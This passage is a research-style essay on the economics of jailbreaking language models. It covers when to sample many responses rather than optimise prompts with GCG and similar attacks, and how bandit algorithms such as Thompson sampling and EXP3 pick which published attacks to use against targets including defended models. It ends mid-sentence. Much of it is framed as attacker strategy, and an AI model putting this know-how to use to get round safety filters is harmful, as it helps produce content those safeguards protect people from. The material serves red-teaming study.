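Many attacks spend nearly all their budget on improving a prompt. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, ask how much of it should go to sampling instead. An attack in their framework takes T optimisation steps and draws n₁, n₂, …, n_T responses from the prompts it has at each step. The attacker chooses T and the n's to get the most harmful response possible, subject to

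(cost of all optimisation steps) + (cost of all responses) ≤ B

Established attacks are special cases of dividing a budget between new prompts, improved prompts and repeated samples. The usual form of GCG, a gradient-based attack, optimises a prompt for hundreds of steps and then samples one response, so sampling takes less than 0.01% of its computation. Best-of-N instead does no optimisation and samples one response to each prompt variant.

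Beyer and colleagues compare three simple schedules, because there are too many choices of T and the n's to search them all. "Optimise-then-sample" draws every response from the final prompt. "Uniform sampling" spreads the responses evenly over all the steps, and "block sampling" spreads them over a block of steps at the end.

They ran five attacks on the first 100 requests in HarmBench: GCG; REINFORCE-GCG, a version that uses a judge's scores as feedback; AutoDAN, which evolves hand-written templates; BEAST, which builds up an added string by searching over likely tokens; and PAIR. The four targets were Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and two models with extra protection. These were a Llama 3 8B with "circuit breakers", a defence that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text, and a "deeply aligned" Llama 2 7B, trained to return to a refusal even after beginning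 to comply. The researchers stored the prompt from every step and sampled many responses to each at a temperature of 0.7, so they could later calculate what any of the schedules would have achieved. The study generated more than five billion tokens.

The prices explain most of the results. On Llama 3.1 8B, one optimisation step took as much computation as this many extra responses of 256 tokens:

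| Attack | Responses for the price of one step |
|---|---|
| PAIR | 35 |
| BEAST | 45 |
| GCG | 92 |
| AutoDAN | 322 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 392 |

One GCG step uses as much of the budget as 92 responses, so a run of 250 steps uses as much as 23,000. Ending the run two steps early would leave enough for 184 responses. Average costs in the paper's appendix imply somewhat different ratios, from about 25 to 420.

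With the optimise-then-sample schedule, matching the original attacks' level of harm took the least computation with 100 to 200 responses per request. For higher levels of harm, the best number was close to 500, the most the researchers tried, so the true optimum may be higher. In the best cases among the combinations of attack and target, the schedule needed about 100 times less computation for the same success rate, or raised the success rate by 37 percentage points with the same computation. PAIR gained less than the other attacks because it already samples a response at every step.

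The gain comes from sampling more responses, not from randomness itself. A single sampled response succeeded 14.1% of the time on average and the greedy response 16.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The choice of schedule made little difference. If every step produced a truly new prompt of equal quality, spreading the responses over the steps should have clearly beaten drawing them all from the last one. One likely reason it didn't is that successive prompts resemble each other, so they tend to fail on the same requests. Another is that uniform sampling uses some of the responses on early prompts, which are weaker with GCG.

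### Easy targets need samples, hard ones need both

The table shows how optimisation and sampling work together in GCG. It gives the share of requests with at least one success within 1 or 50 responses, after 5 and 250 optimisation steps.

| Target | 5 steps, 1 response | 5 steps, 50 responses | 250 steps, 1 response | 250 steps, 50 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 46% | 37% | 79% |
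| Gemma 3 1B | 11% | 44% | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 0% | 4% | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 1% | 7% | 2% | 11% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, five optimisation steps and 50 responses together used a budget equivalent to about 510 responses. This combination succeeded on more requests than 250 steps with a single response, which used 45 times the budget. On the deeply aligned model, neither optimisation nor sampling achieved much alone. The long optimisation seems to have raised the chance of success on many requests from practically zero to a small one, and 50 responses were then enough to succeed on half of them.

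An attacker might skip optimisation. Beyer and colleagues also sampled 1,000 responses to each unmodified request. On Llama 3.1 8B, this succeeded on 61% of requests at a temperature of 0.7 and 71% at 1.0, with less than a twentieth of the computation of a full GCG run. On the deeply aligned model, it succeeded on 9%, up from 4 or 5% with 100 responses. The researchers didn't use as much computation on plain sampling as a full GCG run takes, but at that rate of growth even 23,000 responses would fall well short of 52%.

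A small calculation shows when a step is worth its price. Suppose the present prompt succeeds with a small probability p per response, the remaining budget would pay for B responses, and one step costs as much as c of them. Repeating the prompt fails throughout with probability (1 − p)^B. Taking the step leaves B − c responses, so it helps only if it raises the chance of success above approximately

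p × B ÷ (B − c)

With c = 92 and a budget of 184 responses, one optimisation step would have to double p to make up for the responses it uses. With a budget of 9,200, it would only have to raise p by about 1% of its value, for example from 0.100% to 0.101%. Optimisation therefore suits robust targets, which need a large budget anyway. An attack on an easy target will usually succeed within the first hundred or so responses, before a step could make up for the ones it uses.

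The number of responses also affects which target looks safer. With one response after 250 steps, Gemma 3 1B seems more robust than Llama 3.1 8B, but with 50 responses it is less robust.

### Whether the improvements improve anything

A step has to make the prompt better to be worth any price, and Beyer and colleagues found that most of the optimisers barely did so. For each attack, they compared the success rate of the prompts at every step, with 50 responses each, to that of the first prompt. GCG improved its prompts consistently, and PAIR did to a lesser extent. BEAST made clear progress only on Llama 3.1 8B, and AutoDAN only on the model with circuit breakers. (AutoDAN's templates already worked so well on the two less protected models that they left little room for progress.)

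Ordinary reporting hides this weakness because an attack that samples one response per step gets another chance to succeed at each step, so part of what looks like learning is repeated sampling.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on Google's models, compared improving an attack over several turns with starting afresh. An attacker model had ten turns to get past the target and could see the results of its earlier turns. This procedure was run 20 times on each of 100 requests. If a share s of the runs on a request succeeded on the first turn, then ten independent first turns would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − s)^10. By this estimate, starting afresh did better than the full ten-turn procedure. The estimate slightly understated the success of starting afresh, because it assigned zero probability to any request with no first-turn success in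 20 runs. Each fresh first turn counts as a new variant here, since the attacker model writes a new text each time, so new variants beat improvements in this comparison.

Where GCG improved its prompts, the target model refused less often, but its other answers were no more harmful. REINFORCE-GCG produced nearly the same pattern even though it rewards harmful answers directly, and Beyer and colleagues could not explain why. An attacker who wants a severely harmful answer, not just a compliant one, may therefore do better by sampling many responses and keeping the worst than by optimising the prompt further.

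An optimiser can also search for a prompt that works well when sampled repeatedly. The usual objective makes a particular compliant opening more likely. Beyer and colleagues instead tried making the target's first word less predictable, so that repeated responses differ more. After five steps on Llama 3.1 8B, the new objective succeeded on 64% of requests with 50 responses, compared with 46% for the usual objective. After 250 steps, it was worse with one response (29% against 37%) and slightly better with 50 (84% against 79%). On the model with circuit breakers, it did worse than the usual objective.

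Improving a prompt is more easily worthwhile when the improvement can be reused across many requests. For the Gemini tests, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, an automated system for evolving programs and text, to rewrite the attacker model's instructions, which raised its first-turn success rate from 20% to 26%. Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with a premade prefix reused for every request. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prefix alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests. With the prefix, Best-of-N reached a 74% success rate with 218 variants per request instead of 6,000, a 28-fold reduction. On GPT-4o, 149 variants with the prefix matched the success rate of 6,000 without it.

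These savings are in the number of attempts, and exclude the work of making the prefix and the computation needed to process it. That computation was considerable on Claude, where the prefix contained 100 example exchanges. The random alterations also changed the prefix, so the target had to process the long text again for every variant. That makes r large, and Biroli's formula then implies that an attacker who pays for computation should draw several responses from each variant.

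The search for a better prompt also involves a trade-off between breadth and depth. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) reports that GCG-type attacks work better when they use a fixed optimisation budget to explore more widely instead of refining further.

### Why cheap repeats can win

Beyer and colleagues recommend far more repetition than the general argument for spreading attempts across prompts would suggest, but the two compare repeats with different alternatives. The general argument compares a repeat with a new prompt of similar quality that uses about as much of the budget. Beyer and colleagues compared repeats with an optimisation step that used 35 to 392 times as much of the budget as a repeat and often brought no improvement. Under those conditions, repeating a prompt can be much more effective, even though each further failure lowers the estimate of the prompt's quality.

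The reported results don't show that 150 responses to one optimised prompt beat one response to each of 150 random variants of it. If altering the prompt left its average quality unchanged, the variants would do at least as well per response. But random changes might damage an optimised string, and then repeating it exactly would be better.

Their cost figures do help in choosing M. On Llama 3.1 8B, processing a new prompt cost between 0.6 and 0.8 times as much as one response for four of the attacks, and about 3.2 times as much for AutoDAN. These measured values of r lie in the range where Biroli's calculation for the smaller Qwen model favours about three to eight responses per prompt. An attacker who counts only target calls would set r to zero and sample one response per prompt. The same attacker could therefore make opposite decisions about the same attack after moving from a downloaded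 model to a commercial service with call limits.

The choice of budget unit matters even more for optimisation. If an attacker optimises a prompt on a downloaded model and then uses it against a commercial one, the optimisation takes no calls to the target, while each response takes one. Sampling can then lose its advantage over optimisation if the budget is counted in target calls. Beyer and colleagues count only floating-point operations and leave out the judge's computation, which grows with every extra response. They also note that saving computation shortens the running time proportionally only if the software generates responses in large batches.

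False successes are also a concern when an attack keeps the best of many responses. Two people checked 400 responses that the judge had accepted. They agreed with the judge on 59% of those from the original single-response attacks and 54% of those that were the only accepted response in a run with many samples. Correcting for these errors lowered the success rates within 50 responses by at most three points, because most successful runs had several accepted responses and one real success is enough. The correction works less well if a judge keeps making the same mistake on the same request. Biroli found such a pattern with his lenient judge. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 responses that it alone had flagged were harmful.

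These comparisons of steps with samples all used publicly downloadable models with fewer than ten billion parameters. It is unknown whether the best number of responses is also 100 to 200 on a large commercial model. A stronger target could make each response less likely to succeed, which would favour optimisation, while longer answers would make each response more expensive. Beyer and colleagues also fixed every schedule in advance. They suggest that an attacker could instead use earlier responses to decide, request by request, whether to keep sampling or return to optimising.

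## Learning which attacks work while spending the budget

The plans described so far treat each request separately or divide the budget in advance. An attacker with many requests for one target can also learn along the way, because an attack that succeeds on one request is more likely to work on the next. Each attempt may succeed, and it also gives the attacker information about which attacks to use later. The attacker can therefore use an attempt for exploration, which means trying an attack whose quality is uncertain, or for exploitation, which means using the attack with the best record so far.

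Statisticians study this conflict as the multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces a row of slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payout rates, and can learn about a machine only by playing it. In red teaming, the machines are attacks and the payouts are successes. In the simplest version, each attack has a fixed success rate on the target, averaged over requests.

### Rules for choosing the next attack

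A greedy attacker always uses the attack with the highest estimated success rate. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can fail with three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The chooser starts with an estimate of 50% for each. If the 70% option is tried first and succeeds twice, its estimate rises to 75%. Later results keep that estimate near 70%, so a greedy chooser may never try the two better options.

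A common remedy, epsilon-greedy, picks an option at random for a fixed share of attempts, such as one in ten. This prevents the chooser from getting stuck on one option but keeps wasting attempts on options that have already failed hundreds of times.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules add a bonus for uncertainty to each attack's observed success rate, and choose the attack with the highest total:

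score = (observed success rate) + c × √(ln n ÷ nᵢ)

Here n is the number of attempts so far, nᵢ is the number spent on attack i, and c sets the strength of the bonus. An untried attack has an infinite bonus, so every attack gets at least one attempt. *AMT-X* (2026), a system for attacks that run over several turns of conversation, ranks its techniques with such a rule. After a clear failure, it also drops the technique for the rest of the conversation, deletes the failed turn and adds it back to the turn budget. This makes sense for counting turns, but anyone who pays per call to the target still pays for the deleted turn.

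In Thompson sampling, first proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, the attacker describes their belief about each attack's success rate with a Beta(a, b) distribution. Before each attempt, they draw one random value from each distribution and use the attack with the highest draw. A success adds one to that attack's a, and a failure adds one to its b.

In another example from Russo and colleagues, one option has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, another in 400 of 1,000, and a barely tested one in 2 of 5. Thompson sampling picks each option as often as it is likely to be the best of the three given the evidence, which is about 82%, 0% and 18% of the time. The barely tested option gets some trials because its true success rate might be above 60%, while the one with 400 successes gets practically none because its rate is almost certainly lower than that.

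### A worked update with three attacks

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (October 2026) applies Thompson sampling to attacks that have earlier test results. If an attack succeeded on a share p of requests in those tests, the prior for its success rate is Beta(5p + 1, 5(1 − p) + 1), so the tests count as five attempts, however many there were. Before each request, the scheduler draws once from each attack's distribution and sorts the attacks by their draws. It tries them in that order until one succeeds or the budget for the request runs out, and updates the distributions only afterward.

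Suppose attacks A, B and C succeeded on 60%, 40% and 20% of earlier requests, and their draws for a new request are 0.48, 0.61 and 0.22. The attacker starts with the highest draw, B, which fails, then tries A, which succeeds, and so never tries C.

| Attack | Belief before | Chance of going first | Result | Belief after | New chance of going first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beta(4, 3) | 67% | Success | Beta(5, 3) | 81% |
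| B | Beta(3, 4) | 26% | Failure | Beta(3, 5) | 13% |
| C | Beta(2, 5) | 7% | Not tried | Beta(2, 5) | 6% |

The two results shift the odds strongly towards A because the starting beliefs were weak. C becomes slightly less likely to go first, even though nothing new is known about it, because A now looks better.

If an attacker stops at the first success on each request, attacks later in the order tend to look worse than they are. They are tried only on requests where the earlier attacks failed, and these are harder on average. Suppose attacks A and B both always succeed on the easy half of the requests and never on the hard half. If A always goes first, its recorded success rate will be 50% and B's will be zero, although the two are equally good. B's rate is accurate for an attacker who wants a backup to A, but misleading for one who has to replace A.

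### EXP3 and misleading sequences

Thompson sampling assumes that success rates stay fixed. EXP3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", makes no such assumption, and its guarantee holds for any sequence of results, even one that an opponent has arranged to mislead the attacker. It gives each of n attacks a weight wᵢ, starting at 1, and chooses attack i with probability

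pᵢ = (1 − λ) × wᵢ ÷ (sum of all weights) + λ ÷ n

The second term reserves a share λ of the choices for random picks. A success multiplies the chosen attack's weight by e^(λ ÷ (n × pᵢ)), and a failure leaves it unchanged. Dividing by pᵢ compensates for how rarely the attacker uses some attacks. After a success, the exponent is ten times as large for an attack that had a 5% chance of being chosen as for one that had a 50% chance.

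The guarantee limits regret, the number of successes lost compared with using the single best attack throughout. With n attacks and T requests, the expected regret of EXP3 grows no faster than √(T × n × ln n), up to a constant factor. The average loss per request therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly. For 70 attacks and 9,036 requests, the formula gives about 1,640 lost successes, or 18 per hundred requests, before multiplying by the constant. This is a worst-case limit, and results are usually much better.

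### Finding the best attack or succeeding throughout

Cumulative regret is regret measured over the whole run, and it suits an attacker for whom every success counts. A red teamer who is testing attacks to recommend one for later use cares about simple regret, the difference between the success rates of the best attack and the recommended one. Failures during the test matter to this red teamer only because they use up the budget.

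*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with two trials. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, each patient who gets the worse treatment is harmed, so cumulative regret matters. A cosmetics company testing several creams cares only about the quality of the cream it ends up selling.

Suppose attack A succeeds on 50% of requests and attack B on 30%, and the attacker has 100 requests. Using each attack 50 times yields 10 fewer successes on average than using only A, but A will have the higher observed success rate about 98% of the time. An attacker who settles early on A and uses B only five times gets one fewer success on average than using only A. However, A will have the higher observed rate only about 83% of the time, because five trials are too few to estimate B's success rate well.

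Bubeck and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, the lower its guaranteed cumulative regret, the higher its simple regret must be in some cases. With UCB, simple regret falls only as a power of the number of trials, whereas with equal trials for every option it falls exponentially. Equal allocation has this advantage only when the number of trials is large. For small and moderate budgets, they show that rules designed for low cumulative regret can give better recommendations.

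Other algorithms are designed to recommend an option once the budget is spent. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes one called Successive Rejects, which divides the budget into phases and drops the option with the worst record after each. This concentrates later trials on the options that are hardest to tell apart. It would suit a developer who has to choose one attack for regular tests of future models.

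### Thirty attacks and stale success rates

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling* tests how much an attacker gains from past results, new results and a language model's judgement. The researchers first measured the success rate of each of 30 published attacks on 50 requests. They then ran the schedulers on the 100 harmful requests of a different benchmark, with up to five attempts per request. The schedulers never retry an attack on the same request, so the experiment tests only which attacks to try and in what order. However, at least one of the attacks makes several tries of its own within what counts as a single attempt.

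There were four schedulers:

- Sorting by past success always uses the same order.
- Language-model guidance has GPT-4o rank the attacks for each request, using their past success rates and descriptions of the attacks and the target.
- Thompson sampling starts from past success rates and updates them after each request.
- Guidance plus feedback starts from GPT-4o's ranking and adjusts it using the results on earlier requests.

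The table gives success rates (%) within five attempts on GPT-5.2, with first-attempt rates in brackets. Backtranslation is meant to recover the hidden request from the model's response. SmoothLLM checks whether small changes to the input alter the outcome. LlamaGuard is a separate model that classifies inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe.

| Scheduler | No added defence | Backtranslation | SmoothLLM | LlamaGuard |
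|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past success | 77.0 (36.0) | 62.0 (12.0) | 51.0 (27.0) | 19.0 (3.0) |
| Language-model guidance | 79.0 (39.0) | 67.0 (31.0) | 54.0 (27.0) | 28.0 (5.0) |
| Thompson sampling | 77.6 (43.2) | 62.2 (25.4) | 54.8 (26.2) | 25.4 (5.4) |
| Guidance plus feedback | 79.8 (44.0) | 67.0 (39.0) | 55.0 (27.6) | 34.6 (14.0) |

Without an added defence, the order of attacks made little difference within five attempts, with the schedulers' success rates within three percentage points of one another. When the researchers added LlamaGuard, the success rate from sorting attacks by past success fell from 77% to 19%, because the past results were out of date. The attack previously ranked first was no longer among the ten best, and the one ranked seventh was now the best. The attacks previously ranked fourth and fifth added no successes.

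A stale order explains only part of that fall. LlamaGuard also stops attacks that would otherwise have worked, and even the best scheduler reached 34.6%. The gap of 15.6 points between the best and worst schedulers is a better estimate of how much of the fall the old order caused, though an even better order may exist.

In guidance plus feedback, GPT-4o's ranking mostly determines which attack is chosen. The attack it ranks first gets 30 points, the next gets 29, and so on. The scheduler then adds ln((1 + successes) ÷ (1 + failures)). An attack that has failed 19 times without a success loses only 3 points, so it falls about three places relative to an untried attack. Even 99 straight failures would lower it by fewer than five places. Because feedback has so little effect on the ranking, the results probably depended less on the order of the requests. Over five orders, the rate of success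 within five attempts varied by at most 2 percentage points for guidance plus feedback, compared with 2 to 8 for Thompson sampling.

Giving old results little weight is useful when the target may have changed, but it discards good evidence if the target is still the same. Suppose an attack with a past success rate of 90% stops working after a defence is added, while another attack still succeeds 40% of the time. If the history counts as five attempts, the estimated success rate of the broken attack falls below 40% after 7 straight failures. If it counts as 50 attempts, the number of requests actually recorded, that takes 64 failures.

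### The price of exploration

On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where the past success rates were still accurate, Thompson sampling lowered first-attempt success from 92% to 86.2%. On Gemma-4-26B, first-attempt success fell from 59% to 49.8%. Discounting the history contributes to the loss. The prior for an attack that succeeded on 46 of 50 past requests is Beta(5.6, 1.4), which has a mean of 80% and a wide spread. When a number is drawn for each of 30 attacks, one of the others will often get a higher one.

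Later attempts made up for most of this. Within five attempts, Thompson sampling matched the sorted list's 99% on DeepSeek and reached 87% on Gemma, compared with the list's 90%. An attacker therefore loses little by exploring on the first attempt if they have five attempts per request, but loses more if they have only one.

Thompson sampling also used fewer tokens. On DeepSeek, its attacks averaged 813 tokens per request, compared with 1,366 for the sorted list, even though it made slightly more attempts. It must have chosen attacks that use less text, but only incidentally, since none of the four schedulers accounts for an attack's cost. The rule of ranking attacks by p/c, the chance of success per unit of cost, suggests that dividing each draw by the attack's cost before sorting would be an easy improvement.

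Guidance from a language model can use more tokens than the attacks it schedules. On GPT-5.2 without an added defence, the GPT-4o scheduler used about 11,900 tokens per request, while the attacks used about 2,400. Nearly 90% of the scheduler's input was the same for every request, so a provider can cache it and bill it at a lower rate. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and all other tokens cost the same, guidance plus feedback uses the equivalent of about 5,900 full-price tokens per successful request, compared with 3,100 for Thompson sampling. With LlamaGuard, guidance uses fewer than Thompson sampling, about 38,000 per success against 45,500, because each failed request uses so many attack tokens. Guidance is therefore worth using mainly when attacks use many tokens and rarely succeed.

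In a test on GPT-5.2 without past success rates, trying the attacks in random order succeeded on 5% of requests at the first attempt and 19% within five. Thompson sampling starting from no knowledge reached 40% and 64%. Its first-attempt rate beat the 36% from sorting on past success, so over 100 requests new results were more useful than the history for choosing the first attack. Within five attempts, however, sorting on past success was still 13 points ahead, since finding one good attack takes fewer results than finding four good backups.

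### Seventy attacks and 9,036 practice requests

Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, ask whether someone without expertise could pick effective attacks from the many that are publicly known. They tested 70 attacks on 15 open models with between 270 million and 120 billion parameters. Trying every attack on each of their 9,036 practice requests would take 632,520 attempts per model. A bandit algorithm instead tries one attack per request, or 9,036 attempts in all. (To compare the algorithms, the researchers did collect every response, about 12 million over all models and requests, and then replayed the choices.)

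In the main experiment, which the researchers call a transfer attack, the algorithm learns on the practice requests, stops learning, and then chooses attacks for 1,239 new requests. With one attempt per request, Thompson sampling's success rate on the new requests was 37 percentage points higher than that of random choice, and EXP3's was 27 points higher. EXP3 still chooses some attacks at random after learning stops, which may explain part of the gap between the two algorithms.

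Allowing five distinct attacks per request raised average success to as much as 97%. The models complied with 44% of the new requests without any attack, and the best single attack averaged 73%. Because the models ran with greedy decoding, sending the same input again would have achieved almost nothing, so all of the gain from extra attempts had to come from trying different attacks.

Learning was most useful against targets with unusual weaknesses. On gpt-oss-20b, one of the attacks that did best across all the models succeeded only 6% of the time, while Thompson sampling found other attacks and reached 49%. An attacker who relied on the overall ranking would have concluded that this model was almost immune.

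What the algorithms learned also carried over between subjects. When they practised on every subject except the one they were tested on, their average success changed by at most about 6 points. EXP3 also succeeded on 87% of requests to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 after practising on the 12-billion version, 2 points less than after practising on the larger model itself. An attacker can therefore use a downloaded model, where attempts use only computation, to learn which attacks work, and save the calls to an expensive target for those attacks.

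This worked much less well on a commercial product, Grok, where the attacks EXP3 chose after practice on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on only 21% of requests. Shukla and colleagues describe this as a preliminary test and report that success varied considerably with the settings and the time of day. It is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from a poor choice of attacks and how much from Grok's filters, which would lower the success rate of any attack.

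Three of the algorithms also took the text of each request into account, but they did worse than Thompson sampling, which ignores it. In the tests on unfamiliar subjects, they averaged between 47% and 70%, while Thompson sampling averaged 85%. Shukla and colleagues aren't sure why. GPT-4o's guidance in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* also depends on the request, but it helped. This may be because GPT-4o already has some knowledge of which attacks suit which requests, while the three algorithms had to learn it from one result per request.

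### A misleading order

The simplest alternative to a bandit algorithm is to try all 70 attacks on a small sample of requests and keep the one that succeeds most often. With the same budget of about 9,000 attempts, the sample can contain 129 requests. Shukla and colleagues point out that an unlucky sample can mislead this method. For Llama 3.1 70B, they found an order of the practice requests in which a weak attack based on encoding the text did best on the first 129. An attacker who then used that attack succeeded on 5.1% of the new requests, compared with 67.2% for Thompson sampling given the same order.

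The result shows that the method can fail badly, but not that it often will, because the researchers looked for an order that would mislead it. In a random sample of 129 requests, the standard error of an attack's measured success rate is at most 4.4 points, so an attack with a true success rate of 5% would almost never beat one with a rate of 67%. Shuffling the requests first would remove most of the danger. Thompson sampling did better on the arranged order because it kept learning from the other 8,900 requests. Unlike EXP3, it has no guarantee against such orders.

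The order of events in a test can mislead an attacker even if nobody intended it to. Benchmarks often group requests by topic, which can be fixed by shuffling them. A developer may also change a safeguard halfway through a test, and handling that requires an algorithm that keeps learning.

### Small budgets

Few attackers can make 9,000 practice requests. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes a team's entry in Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, in which the team attacked coding assistants that other teams had hardened. The team divided its work into a probing stage, to gather information, and a tournament stage, which counted towards the score. To choose a planner, they simulated 200 probing conversations that used seven types of attack in turn, followed by 200 tournament conversations. The table shows success rates in the tournament stage.

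| Target | Each attack in turn | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 85.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 29.0% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 87.0% |

Learning added 5 to 8 points on the two easier targets and up to 41.5 on Claude. On Llama, every type of attack succeeded more than half the time, so even always choosing the best type could add little. The gain from learning depends on how much the attacks differ, as does the advantage of switching attacks over retrying the same one.

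Horal and colleagues chose UCB, although Thompson sampling did better on Claude, because UCB kept using a wider range of attacks. The range stayed wide because they set c = 2, which makes the bonus in the UCB formula worth 85 percentage points even after about 29 conversations per attack. An attack with twice as many trials has a bonus 25 points smaller, so UCB ranks it first only if its success rate is at least 25 points higher. When the team also used UCB to choose among ten categories of harm, it spread the conversations almost evenly, because there were too few for the bonus to shrink.

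The team officially scored 34.9% in the second tournament, where it used the planner, and 12.3% in the third, even though it had refined the attacks and extended the planning. The team attributes the decline to defenders adapting. Learning which of the seven attacks works best doesn't help much if none of them works well any more.

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) studied even smaller budgets. It trained ten attacker models, each to write in a particular style, and used a bandit algorithm to choose among them. Against GPT-4o, the UCB version succeeded on 29.8% of requests with one attempt and 93.3% with ten. A rival method without a bandit succeeded on 48.2% with one attempt but only 82.4% with ten. The judge checked only for stock refusal phrases, so the absolute figures are probably too high.

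If the learning starts afresh with each request, UCB uses all ten attempts to try each of the ten styles once and has none left to reuse the styles that worked. The high success rate with ten attempts could then come entirely from trying many styles, not from learning which ones work. Ziakas and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may not find the best style under a strict limit on calls.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the bandit improved first-attempt success less when the attacker models were specially trained. With untrained attackers, choosing with a bandit instead of at random raised success from 38.5% to 50.9%. With trained attackers, the bandit raised it only from 55.8% to 58.7%, a difference of about three requests in a test set of 104.

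### How many later requests are needed?

Exploration pays when the extra successes on later requests exceed the successes it gives up:

(later requests) × (gain per request) > (successes lost while exploring)

Suppose an attacker has an attack that succeeds on 30% of requests and is considering a new one. There is a 10% chance that the new attack succeeds on 60% of requests, and a 90% chance that it never works. Trying it once has a 6% chance of success, so the attacker gives up 0.24 expected successes by not using the old attack. A success would show that the new attack works on 60% of requests, and switching to it would add 0.3 expected successes per later request. The expected gain from the trial is therefore 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.018 successes per later request, which exceeds the initial loss if at least 14 more requests follow.

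If that trial fails, a second is worthwhile only if at least 36 requests remain, and after two failures a third is worthwhile only if at least 93 remain. The attacker should therefore explore early and give up sooner when the list is short. Thompson sampling does not account for how many requests remain. It explores as readily on the last request as it would with a thousand left, although an attacker who only wants successes cannot use what the last request reveals. An attacker who knows the length of the list should switch to greedy choices near the end.

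By the same reasoning, exploration could have gained only a limited amount on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Over 100 requests, Thompson sampling had 5.8 fewer first-attempt successes than the sorted list. The sorted list already succeeded 92% of the time, so even a perfect attack would gain only 0.08 successes per request. Thompson sampling would need at least 73 more requests to make up the loss, and could never do so if no better attack exists. On GPT-5.2, exploration made up for its losses within the 100 requests, since Thompson sampling's average over the whole run was higher than the sorted list's.

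An attacker with no information about the attacks loses nothing by exploring, because the alternative is to choose at random. But exploring many attacks takes many requests. Ranking two attacks correctly about 95% of the time takes roughly 7 trials of each if they succeed on 60% and 20% of requests, but roughly 130 of each if the rates are 60% and 50%. Even seven trials each of 70 attacks take 490 requests. Another test by Shukla and colleagues is consistent with this. Success fell sharply for all the bandit algorithms when they had no practice requests and had to learn on the 1,239 test requests themselves. It would make more sense for an attacker with a few dozen requests to cut the list to a handful of promising attacks before exploring.

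Small differences in success rate take many trials to detect, but they also matter less. Choosing an attack that works 50% of the time over one that works 60% of the time loses an average of one success in every ten requests, so running 130 trials of each to tell them apart is worthwhile only for an attacker with many hundreds of requests still to make. An attacker who wants an answer to a single request can use past success rates but gains nothing from adding to them.

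## Finding a success and recognising it

A success helps an attacker only if it occurs within the budget and the attacker can tell it from a failure. Discoverability here means the chance that both happen. Some attacks work so rarely that few attackers would see them succeed. Others produce many useless answers that look like successes, and an attacker who stops at the first of these stops too early.

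### Rare successes and small tests

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, while one that succeeds 30% of the time has a 99.9% chance. Most people who try the first attack 20 times will therefore see no success and wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

Twenty straight failures don't show that an attack never works. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of 20 straight failures is (1 − p)^20, which is still 5% when p is about 14%. Twenty failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out rates above 1% takes 299 straight failures, and a single failure rules out only rates above 95%. Trying many attacks once each is therefore a good way to find one that works, but it gives almost no evidence that any particular attack doesn't work.

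The 14% is an upper limit on the chance of success, not an estimate of it. An attacker with the Beta(0.2, 1.8) belief used earlier would estimate that chance at 0.9% after 20 failures and would be right to switch. A developer who wants to declare the target safe from that attack needs the limit instead, and many more attempts to lower it.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much two attacks can differ in this respect, using 100 requests and 100 attempts per request on models without added defences. The attacks were Best-of-N and the fixed re-encoding described earlier, which relies on the target's randomness for variety. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded and the median number of attempts to the first success.

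| Target | Attack | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Median attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Re-encoding | 49.9 | 87.8 | 95 | 1.8 |
| | Best-of-N | 11.3 | 49.6 | 89 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Re-encoding | 49.7 | 90.2 | 96 | 1.8 |
| | Best-of-N | 17.4 | 54.2 | 92 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Re-encoding | 51.7 | 82.0 | 97 | 1.5 |
| | Best-of-N | 4.3 | 23.5 | 62 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Re-encoding | 60.6 | 86.1 | 92 | 1.3 |
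| | Best-of-N | 15.3 | 62.5 | 95 | 7.8 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the two attacks look nearly equal after 100 attempts, with re-encoding at 95% success and Best-of-N at 89%. But re-encoding succeeded on about half of single attempts and Best-of-N on about a ninth, so the gap would be much larger for an attacker with a budget of one or two attempts. On the 70-billion-parameter model, Best-of-N had only a quarter of re-encoding's success rate per attempt but eventually succeeded on three more requests.

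The medians understate how many attempts rare successes take. For a request with k successes among the 100 stored attempts, the researchers count 101 ÷ (k + 1) attempts, the average position of the first success if the attempts come in random order. A request with one success therefore counts as 50.5 attempts, but a request with a true success rate of 1% takes 100 on average. The medians also exclude requests with no success, so the median of 25.2 for Best-of-N on Gemma leaves out 38 of the 100 requests.

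### How many flagged responses are real

An attacker who sends hundreds of attempts will usually have a judge pick out the promising responses. With TPR and FPR again as the shares of real successes and of failures that the judge flags, Bayes' rule gives

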